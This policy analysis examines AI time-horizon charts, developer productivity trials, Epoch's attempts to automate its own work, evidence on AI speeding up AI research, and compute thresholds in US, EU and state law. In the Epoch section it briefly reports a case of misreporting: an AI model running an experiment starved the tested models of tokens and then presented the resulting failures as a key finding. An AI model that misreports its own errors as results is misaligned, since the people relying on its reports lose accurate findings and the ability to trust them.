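The title of the White House chart specifies both software engineering and a 50% success rate, but the accompanying text specifies neither. In that text, the Council of Economic Advisers writes that the length of tasks AI can successfully complete has doubled every seven months for six years, and infers that AI is becoming better able to manage larger projects "on its own". Someone who reads the paragraph and only glances at the chart would take this as a claim about unsupervised work in general, with no stated failure rate. The sentences just before the claim are more careful, stating that current agents cannot carry out substantive projects by themselves or fully replace even a remote executive assistant. The chapter reuses the opening of the Council's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, issued in January 2026.

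Federal Reserve staff plotted 25 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.4. Their note under the chart correctly defines the horizon as the task length at which a fitted curve predicts 50% success, and it discloses that the chart leaves out the 95% confidence intervals. This is better practice than the White House's, but readers still can't tell how large the uncertainty is. For Opus 4.5, the missing interval runs from under two hours to over 20 hours.

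The omission matters most at the right-hand edge of the chart. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a time horizon of 12 hours, while GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, released the same day or within the following month, are all at about six. Opus 4.6 falls to about seven hours when METR's public tasks are left out, so the gap is weak evidence for either conclusion a reader could draw from it, that one company has a commanding lead or that the trend has ended.

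### AISI's own time horizons

AISI is the only government body among these that measured time horizons itself. Its trends report, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that the length of cyber tasks models could complete half the time grew from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. AISI gave the doubling time as roughly eight months and called this an upper bound, so the true pace could be faster. The report's executive summary gives the eight-month figure without the words "upper bound", so a minister who read only the summary would have mistaken a cautious limit for AISI's best estimate.

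By February 2026, AISI's estimate was 4.7 months. Part of the change is real acceleration, but the two figures also cover different periods. The trend in the first report starts in early 2023, and the newer one starts in late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. AISI had also improved its human baseline by timing experts on over a third of the tasks, whereas the trends report relied on experts' estimates of how long each task takes. The switch from a 50% to an 80% threshold does not explain the difference, because AISI's November 2025 estimate was eight months at both thresholds.

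The 4.7-month doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results since late 2024, using the same 80% threshold. The two organizations used different tasks, so the agreement is good evidence that the pace is about right. It is weaker evidence that their shared method captures what matters in a real cyberattack.

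Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then far exceeded the trend, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. Its suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest of them 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per task, because without the limit the models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. The published horizons therefore understate what the models can do with more tokens.

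AISI's update includes an example sentence that reports such a result in full. There, AISI puts the 80% horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes of expert time and specifies that this is an estimate for its own test setup, a budget of 2.5 million tokens, and cyber tasks similar to those in the suite. No other document in the table contains a sentence as complete. But the sentence is too long for a headline, and AISI opens its post with the simpler statement that task length has been doubling every few months.

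### Human time and machine time

METR's Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original paper, published a note in January 2026 on how people misread the chart. His first correction is that a time horizon measures human labor, not how long an AI can work independently. According to METR, models are typically several times faster than people on tasks the models complete, partly because they often write in one go a program that a person would build step by step. A model with a five-hour horizon might therefore finish a five-hour task in an hour.

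Running for a long time does not prove that a model has a long time horizon either. If a model solves a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems in a row, then by METR's definition it has done a one-hour task a thousand times, because a thousand people could have shared the work. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones.

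The White House phrase "on its own" encourages this misreading, as does METR's 2025 comment, which presents the trend as evidence of "long-duration autonomous work". The distinction would matter in a regulation, because a rule requiring a human check after every four hours of unattended operation would be unrelated to a four-hour time horizon.

### What can safely be delegated

A 50% horizon of two hours does not mean that an office can hand over all its tasks of up to two hours. A simple calculation shows what it would gain. Let T be the time a person needs for the task, c the time needed to check the model's work, and p the chance that the model succeeds. After delegating, someone spends c on checking and, with probability 1 − p, has to do the task anyway. The expected human time is

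c + (1 − p)T

which is less than T only if c is less than pT. For two-hour tasks at 50% success, checking must take under an hour. Ten such tasks would take a person 20 hours. With half an hour of checking each, delegation brings this down to 15 hours, and with an hour of checking each it saves nothing.

The calculation assumes that the checker catches every failure and that failures do no damage. Where these assumptions don't hold, Kwa writes, a task may need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating. METR cannot tell from its data which tasks meet that standard. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them flawed. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

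A doubled horizon also does not double the amount of work an office can automate. A more capable model may need help half as often, but Kwa expects its failures to be more complicated and take people longer to sort out.

Reliability is also the main objection in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's response to the alarm on social media when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May 2026. Marcus considers a 50% success rate an arbitrary and low bar. Some commentators worried that Mythos had "broken" the chart by solving nearly all of METR's tasks, but Marcus replied that plenty of room remains at 80% or 95% success.

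Marcus is right that the 50% chart cannot show whether a model is dependable. But even at a higher threshold, a model can still be too capable for the test tasks to measure. AISI was already using 80% when Mythos Preview solved all of AISI's longest cyber tasks on every attempt. METR also found almost the same doubling time at 80% as at 50%, so raising the threshold barely changes the trend. The objection is therefore a strong argument against using the chart to decide what to delegate today, but a much weaker one against using it to judge how fast models are improving.

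### Software and other work

Kwa reports that when METR applied its method outside software, horizons were fairly similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer through its visual interface, partly because models perceive screens poorly. If that ratio held for Opus 4.5, its horizon of nearly five hours on software would be three to seven minutes on visual computer use. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

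Even within software, task length does not always predict success. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and the models' success rate. Price should roughly track how long a job takes an engineer, and Kwa does not know why it doesn't predict success there.

The rate of growth carries over to other fields better than the level does. METR found similar exponential trends in several of them, and AISI cites this work in its trends report but cautions that doubling times may not match exactly. Marcus doubts that even the rate will generalize. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, a 2025 essay written with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, he suspects that developers have created much extra training data for software benchmarks in particular, which is harder to do where no program can check the answers. Marcus and Davis acknowledge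 that METR never claims in its paper to cover tasks in general, and they direct their criticism at the social media posts that did make that claim.

Officials still have good reason to care about software. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, a guide for policymakers, argues that much of AI research is software engineering, so models that program well could speed up the development of their successors. The chart may therefore be an early indicator of AI progress, but an eight-hour horizon on software tasks is not an estimate of how many clerks, nurses or executive assistants AI could replace.

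### A precise score

Kwa writes that he has no idea whether the "true" horizon of Opus 4.5 is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The intervals around horizon estimates have usually extended by a factor of about two in each direction, and they are wider for recent models. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, but Kwa still sees little sense in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

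The data table behind the Federal Reserve's chart lists Opus 4.6 at 11.98 hours, which is precise to 36 seconds. METR's own researchers have produced estimates for the same model ranging from about 5 to 14.5 hours. The table also rounds GPT-2 and GPT-3 to zero hours, so it cannot be used to recompute the long-run doubling time.

A revision to the chart can look like a change in a model, as it does with GPT-5. The Safety Report gives the model's 50% horizon as just over two hours, and the Federal Reserve gives 3.38 hours. The figure rose because METR enlarged its task suite and corrected its software between the two documents, not because the model improved. The revision also changed how GPT-5 compares with Opus 4.5, which came out three and a half months later. Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times as long as GPT-5's on the old figures and 1.4 times as long on the Federal Reserve's. Treating these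 two models as a trend would give a doubling time of just over three months on the old figures and almost seven on the new ones. An official who compares models should take both numbers from the same edition of the chart.

### A forecast

METR's comment and the Safety Report both extend the trend into the future, on the condition that it continues. That condition is easy to forget, but the projections depend heavily on it. AISI describes its fitted curve as "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law", and within three months it revised its own estimate of the doubling time from eight months to 4.7. Starting from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes, that revision raises the task length projected after two years from about two hours to about nine.

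Marcus calls careless extrapolation of this kind the "trillion pound baby fallacy". A baby may double its weight in its first four months, but it will not keep doubling at that rate into adulthood. Shortages of energy or chips could end the growth in time horizons, as could the limits of training models for tasks that a program can check. This is a sound warning against treating the trend as permanent, but it does not include a date for the slowdown, which is hard to predict. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a commentary on METR's January 2026 update, predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, but by May 2026 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above AISI's earlier trend for cyber tasks.

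The Safety Report addresses the problem by placing the trend beside four scenarios for 2030, developed with the OECD, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It considers all four plausible. This is more useful to officials than a single date because they can look for policies that would work in more than one scenario.

Nobody has settled what very long horizons would mean. METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most human projects that last months involve other people. Kwa asks whether a model with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job independently. METR has no tasks that would answer this. Forecasts at that range are also very sensitive to their assumptions. In the AI Futures Project's model, changing the setting for how quickly the growth itself speeds up can move the arrival of the first automated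 coder from 2028 to 2050. Kwa notes that there is little data for choosing that setting.

### Watching the slope

Kwa considers the slope of the long-run trend more important than any one model's horizon, and *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* makes the same point for policymakers. According to the guide, if the trend continues, it hardly matters whether the best model's true horizon is 12 hours or 16.

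The long-run slope is the most reliable number on the time-horizon chart. The recent slope matters more for planning but is less certain. METR's tasks differ in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13 doublings. If METR had misjudged its longest tasks by a factor of two, growth across that whole range would be off by one doubling in 13, which would change the doubling time by only 7 or 8%. Over a single recent year, with perhaps three doublings, the same mistake would change the doubling time by a quarter or more. METR's Tom Cunningham has raised this concern about the acceleration in 2025, because most of the longer tasks have no measured human times.

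Advice to watch the slope is incomplete without a starting date. In April 2026, the White House economists gave a doubling time of seven months, after METR had put it at a little over four months since 2023. Their own chart offers some evidence of the faster rate. If horizons had doubled every seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour in February 2025, Opus 4.5 would have reached about two and a half hours that November. METR estimated twice that, though its wide interval includes the lower figure. An official who cites a doubling time should at least say whether it starts in 2019 or in 2024.

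The slope of the time-horizon chart is little help in decisions about a model that already exists, and direct tests are more informative. AISI has models attempt simulated attacks on small company networks that have no active defenders. A later version of Mythos Preview completed one 32-step attack in six of ten attempts.

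## Tests of AI on real work

Researchers can also test AI on the work that people are paid to do. An official can tell a minister that "experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI" without explaining a success threshold or a logarithmic scale. But the result may not hold elsewhere, because it depends on who did the work, how well they knew it, which model they used and what the researchers compared it with. Changing any of these can reverse the result.

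Jobs are also hard to divide into separate tasks. In 2025 Epoch AI gave the example of email. Models could already write a plausible message faster than any person, but a good reply often depends on the sender's calendar, an earlier conversation or whether the sender wants the job on offer. Benchmarks mostly leave such context out, and their scoring programs can miss what an employer would notice. According to METR's *Notes*, when repairs by recent AI agents pass the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, the software's maintainers would still reject about half of them.

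### METR's trial with software developers

METR ran the best-known test of AI on real work between February and June 2025, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks they already intended to do, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI tools were allowed for each one, so that the developers couldn't save AI for the tasks that suited it. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

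The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI than without it, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Before starting, they had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

The misjudgment may matter more today than the slowdown, because surveys about AI and productivity rely on this kind of estimate. In May 2026 METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, who estimated that their work was 1.4 to 2 times as valuable as it would be without AI, based on median answers. METR gives reasons to doubt that the gain is so large. METR (2026) also asked separately about speed and value, defining value as what workers, their teams or their managers would find valuable. For example, making a chart in a tenth of the time adds little value if nobody needed the chart.

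The 19% figure describes tools from early 2025 and is now out of date, but it still shows how two sound studies can leave an official with opposite impressions. In March 2025 METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at just under an hour, and in July it reported that developers who used this model and its predecessor were slower. Joel Becker, who led the trial, has compared the two results in a talk for AI Engineer, a conference for software developers. METR's time-horizon tasks are new to everyone and are scored by a program, whereas the developers in the trial knew their code very well and had to meet their projects' standards. Newcomers to a project can take many times as long as its maintainers, so a model that can replace a newcomer for an hour may save an expert only a few minutes, which the expert can easily lose by checking the model's work.

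### Why the trial became harder to run

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 others submitted more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues published the raw results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and warned against relying on them.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
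|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten of the same developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals include zero, so the data are consistent with no effect. The more serious problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part told METR that they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers more selective.

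Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI makes no difference to eight of them and cuts the other two to half an hour each. AI then saves three hours out of 20, or 15%. If the developer keeps those two tasks out of the trial, the researchers will measure a saving of zero.

For this reason METR (2026) considers its estimates a likely lower bound. It believes that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much. Time had also become difficult to measure because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, describes posts that presented the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity boost despite these warnings. The number is in METR's results, but it comes from ten people and METR itself doesn't trust it.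 Citing the 19% slowdown as the effect of today's AI would be just as wrong.

### Two studies of Claude Fable 5

One of METR's ideas for replacing the trial was to give everyone the same task, which it tried in a pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026). METR randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model further training. This design removes the two main problems of the earlier one, because participants didn't have to give up AI and couldn't hold back tasks.

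People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. This compares two models, so it doesn't measure the benefit of using AI over working without it. It also doesn't mean that the Fable 5 group's final script was 1.8 times as fast, since each further improvement to a program is usually harder to find than the last. The pilot covered a single task with an easily measured goal, and METR released it as a research note, which gets less review than its full research posts.

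*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026), a very different study of the same model, appeared that month. It uses a suspension of access to Fable 5 as a natural experiment. A U.S. export control directive cut off every customer on June 12, 2026, and access did not return until July 1. The strongest model still available, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark. The study's main measure is the merge rate, the share of a developer's proposed code changes that end up in the project. The researchers tracked this rate among Fable 5 users before, during and after the suspension, and compared it with the rate among developers who had never used the model. They concluded that higher-scoring models did not get more work done.

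METR's pilot and the merge study don't contradict each other, although the pilot might lead an official to expect the better model to make a government's programmers nearly twice as fast, while the merge study suggests there is little reason to pay for it. METR compared Fable 5 with an older model than Opus 4.8 and measured time on a fixed task, while the merge study measured how often projects accepted the changes developers chose to submit. If people with a better model attempt harder changes, their merge rate can stay the same while their work becomes more valuable. Faster writing also won't get more changes accepted if reviewers are the bottleneck. In a May 2026 note on this problem, METR distinguishes AI's effect on the tasks people used to do, the tasks they do now and the value of their output, and shows that the three can differ substantially.

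The merge study is probably the better guide for a department choosing a coding tool for its existing staff, because it covers ordinary work in real projects. But its result depends on the assumption that both groups' merge rates would have changed in the same way without the suspension. The pilot is more relevant to how quickly an AI company can improve its own training programs.

### Epoch's tests on its own work

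In October 2026 Epoch tested whether AI could do its employees' jobs (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*). Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers and research project design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt per task without human help.

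Epoch graded the results with rubrics, lists of requirements that it would also apply to an employee's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but a task is ready for automation only when a model meets 100% of them.

Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these outputs if an employee had submitted it, so the 65% figure doesn't mean that AI can do two-thirds of the job. The requirements the models met may also have been the easier ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models under test too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A manager would have to understand the experiment to catch this, which would cancel much of the saving from delegating it. Models generally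 did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even though it had many examples of Epoch's graphic style.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the standard for employees, not even the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

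Epoch's "not yet" verdict is easy to understand, but it depends partly on which tasks Epoch kept. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. So AI was already doing a small part of the work when the verdict was still "not yet". If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, the verdict will stay negative as long as any hard task remains.

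The sample is also small, and the judges were deciding whether a machine could replace them. Epoch's evidence is convincing on whether these models could do the tasks unsupervised in autumn 2026, but much weaker on other offices and on how soon the answer will change. Hong and colleagues expect people to keep each task until AI reaches the required quality, and then hand it over. A labor ministry that tracks only fully automated tasks could therefore see little change for a long time, even while the models' work steadily improves.

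### Research speed at Anthropic

In its most ambitious study of real work, METR examined whether AI is speeding up the development of AI. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), their time added up to about two and a half full-time positions. The staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

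METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR added that it would not be surprised if the actual factor were 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny reports that scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic made about two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year, which doesn't mean its models became twice as capable. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give factors from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because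 its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If that guess is right and the pace has risen by a factor of 1.9, then AI alone has raised it by a factor of about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

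The difference between 1.7 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic attached importance to a doubling. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the same report. Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An official could have read "not yet" in August and "plausibly yes" in November,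 although the estimates behind the two answers were almost the same.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the aim was to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that there were redactions, and it included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

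Readers can therefore examine the argument from benchmark scores, but for much of the rest they have to trust METR. For example, METR reports that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and infers that METR has a stronger case than it was allowed to publish. He may be right, but METR cautions that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. An official should not count the redacted material as proof of rapid acceleration, or assume that Anthropic hid it because it was alarming. Legislators can ask to see it, and Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic, an idea from the journalist Kelsey Piper.

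The summary line of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) simplified the finding further, stating that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. It left out the restriction to well-specified tasks, the condition an official would most need to reconcile METR's result with Epoch's.

A month before METR's assessment, Epoch had published a much less impressive result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models had to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one in a recent human-authored paper they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Both findings can be true, because a company could double its pace by having AI take over enough of the programming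 and analysis, even if no model could carry a research project from idea to result. Whether AI is speeding up AI research and whether it can do that research are easy to confuse in a briefing. The best available evidence in autumn 2026 suggested that AI was probably speeding up the research by a lot but could not do it on its own.

Counts of activity measure research speed even less directly. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In a METR note, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive, which is a large gain but far less than eightfold.

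### Benchmark horizons and company data

AI companies have begun to publish how their own staff use agents. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that overall progress would probably rise more slowly than the company's counts of code and experiments. OpenAI published more detailed data in November. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents complete 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The two statements are compatible, because the September definition includes no success rate, but they give very different impressions of what the intern can do.

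The writer Ramez Naam used such data to argue that METR's chart and forecasts based on it are badly misleading. Naam took OpenAI's figures from *Research acceleration* (2026), a November 18 post with the same main title as the September one, and Google's from the technical description of its model Gemini 4 Argon. At 80% success, the horizon estimated from benchmarks for a matching model was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. When Naam instead used the 26.7-hour estimate for the best models of September 1, the ratios rose to 133 and 177, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

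Naam's benchmark figures come from a conversion of Epoch Capabilities Index scores into time horizons, not from METR's measurements, and the conversion seems to give very high values. METR's longest measured horizon in November was 27 hours at 50% success, almost the same as the converted figure for September at 80% success. In METR's first paper, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. At that ratio, 27 hours at 50% would be about 4.5 to 7 hours at 80%, which is 22 to 34 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. The 133-fold gap therefore comes largely from the conversion, while the 33-fold gap is easier to defend.

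The gap also shrinks at a lower success threshold. If agents complete 46% of tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, OpenAI's 50% horizon is probably between two and three hours, and METR's 27-hour horizon is roughly ten times as long.

A tenfold gap could come solely from differences in whose time is measured. METR times people who are new to a project, whereas OpenAI estimates the time its own researchers would need, and they presumably know their systems. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on identical repairs, so a task that counts as three hours inside OpenAI might count as 15 hours or more on METR's scale. The tenfold gap is therefore a poor measure of how much benchmarks exaggerate, although the two sets of data may still disagree, because the tasks differ in other ways.

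Naam lists three objections from critics: the Epoch Capabilities Index might not be the ideal measure, Anthropic may simply be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, and some tasks may be impossible. The objection to the index is strong, for the reasons above. Anthropic's lead matters less to the 33-fold and 41-fold ratios, because those compare matching models. Nobody can check how Anthropic's agents would do, because the company has not published comparable data. Naam calls this irresponsible and wants all AI companies to publish the kind of detail that OpenAI has.

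Impossible tasks could greatly shorten the time horizons measured from workplace data. METR removes tasks it finds to be broken, but employees will sometimes ask an agent for something nobody could do with the information given. If 15% of delegated tasks were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a success curve as shallow as the one for Claude Opus 4.5, that requirement alone would make the horizon almost 11 times shorter. The true share of impossible tasks is unknown, so an 80% horizon from workplace data is much less certain than it appears.

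Naam's most important claim is that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. If that continues, it would undermine the chart's slope, which is the part that has held up best. Four months is a short period, though, and employees tend to hand over harder work as their tools improve. OpenAI wrote in September that its researchers were giving agents increasingly complex tasks and that the agents were succeeding more often. Two tasks that would each take an hour can differ greatly in difficulty, so a shift towards harder ones would hide some of the models' improvement. OpenAI could measure how much by running its newer models on a fixed sample of the tasks its staff delegated in June.

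## Training compute as a legal threshold

Legislators chose training compute as a threshold because they wanted a number that developers know before a model exists. Tests like METR's and Epoch's need a finished model, and people can dispute every result. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the EU's AI Act and California's frontier AI law all single out models trained with more than a fixed amount of compute. Developers can read the amount from their own records, but everyone else has to estimate it, including the officials who want to know which models a threshold will cover.

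### How outsiders estimate training compute

Epoch uses two main methods. One starts from the size of the model, which is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. For every token of training text, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more when the software works out how to adjust the parameters. The total is therefore

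C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and for these N counts only the active ones. Meta published both figures for Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024: 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

The other method starts from the hardware:

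C ≈ number of chips × time × peak speed × utilization

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training run achieves. For the same model, Meta reported 30.84 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips and a utilization of 38% to 43%. An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second in the 16-bit number format that most developers then used. Multiplying the chip time, 1.11 × 10^11 seconds, by this speed and by the utilization gives a total between 4.2 × 10^25 and 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP. This is 10 to 25% more than the first method's result, which is close for two calculations that share no inputs.

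The estimates agree so well because Meta disclosed nearly everything. Without the utilization figure, an outsider might have assumed anything from 30 to 50%, and the result would have ranged from 3.3 × 10^25 to 5.5 × 10^25. Most leading developers now publish neither the size of their models nor their chip time, so Epoch has to work from indirect clues, such as the size of a company's data centers or the price of using the model.

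Epoch labels each estimate in its database by how uncertain it is. The true value should have a 90% chance of being within a factor of 3 of a "confident" estimate, 10 of a "likely" one and about 30 of a "speculative" one. Even a confident estimate of 6 × 10^25 therefore has a range of 2 × 10^25 to 1.8 × 10^26, which includes California's threshold of 10^26.

The growth rate of training compute is more certain than the estimates for individual models. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. In 2024, it estimated fourfold to fivefold growth a year. At these rates, the largest training runs grow from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in 15 to 20 months. If Epoch's estimates for all recent models were three times too high, growth over five years would still have been about fourfold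 a year. But a threefold error in the estimate for a single model could put that model on the wrong side of a legal threshold.

### The thresholds in law

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, required developers to tell the government about the training, security and safety tests of any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. A much lower threshold, 10^23, applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. The order also covered computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of more than 10^20 operations a second. People often confuse this figure, which is a speed, with the other two, which are totals. A cluster at this limit would need about 12 days at full capacity to perform 10^26 operations, or 29 days at 40% utilization.

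President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. As far as is publicly known, no developer had by then released a model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

| Rule | Compute threshold | Main consequence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
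| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notification, risk assessment and incident reports | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| US AI Diffusion Framework | 10^26 | Export controls on model weights | Abandoned in May 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Published safety information and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Similar to California's | Signed in December 2025 |
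| US Executive Order 14409 | None | Voluntary access for the government before release | Signed in June 2026 |

The EU's threshold is ten times lower than the American ones, and it works differently. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk". The provider must notify the European Commission but may argue that its model lacks the capabilities the law is concerned with. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and it can change the threshold without new legislation.

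California enacted a compute threshold on its second attempt. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold but requires much less of developers. SB 53 counts compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original training run. Its most demanding duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a figure legislators raised from $100 million in response to opposition. A California Assembly committee analysis lists this increase among several changes that narrowed the bill, along with the removal of mandatory independent audits.

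The California Legislature knew that the compute threshold in *California SB 53* (2025) might fail. The law includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. It also requires a state agency to review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025 with the same 10^26 compute threshold and added a second test, a training cost above $100 million. That version also covered some models trained on the outputs of a frontier model, regardless of how much compute their own training used. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on the condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law. Illinois has since become the third state with such a law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating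 the Frontier* (2026).

The federal government has meanwhile stopped using compute as a threshold. Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), uses the term "covered frontier model" but sets no compute threshold for it. Agencies were to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities within 60 days, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which results make a model "covered". Developers of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order does not require them to do so, and it rules out any reading that would create a licensing requirement.

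### Where the numbers came from

Neither the 2023 order nor the AI Act cites Epoch or explains its choice of threshold, so the public record doesn't support the common practice of crediting Epoch with both. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, had offered the American figure of 10^26 FLOP before the order, as an example of a simple cutoff for models that might have dangerous capabilities.

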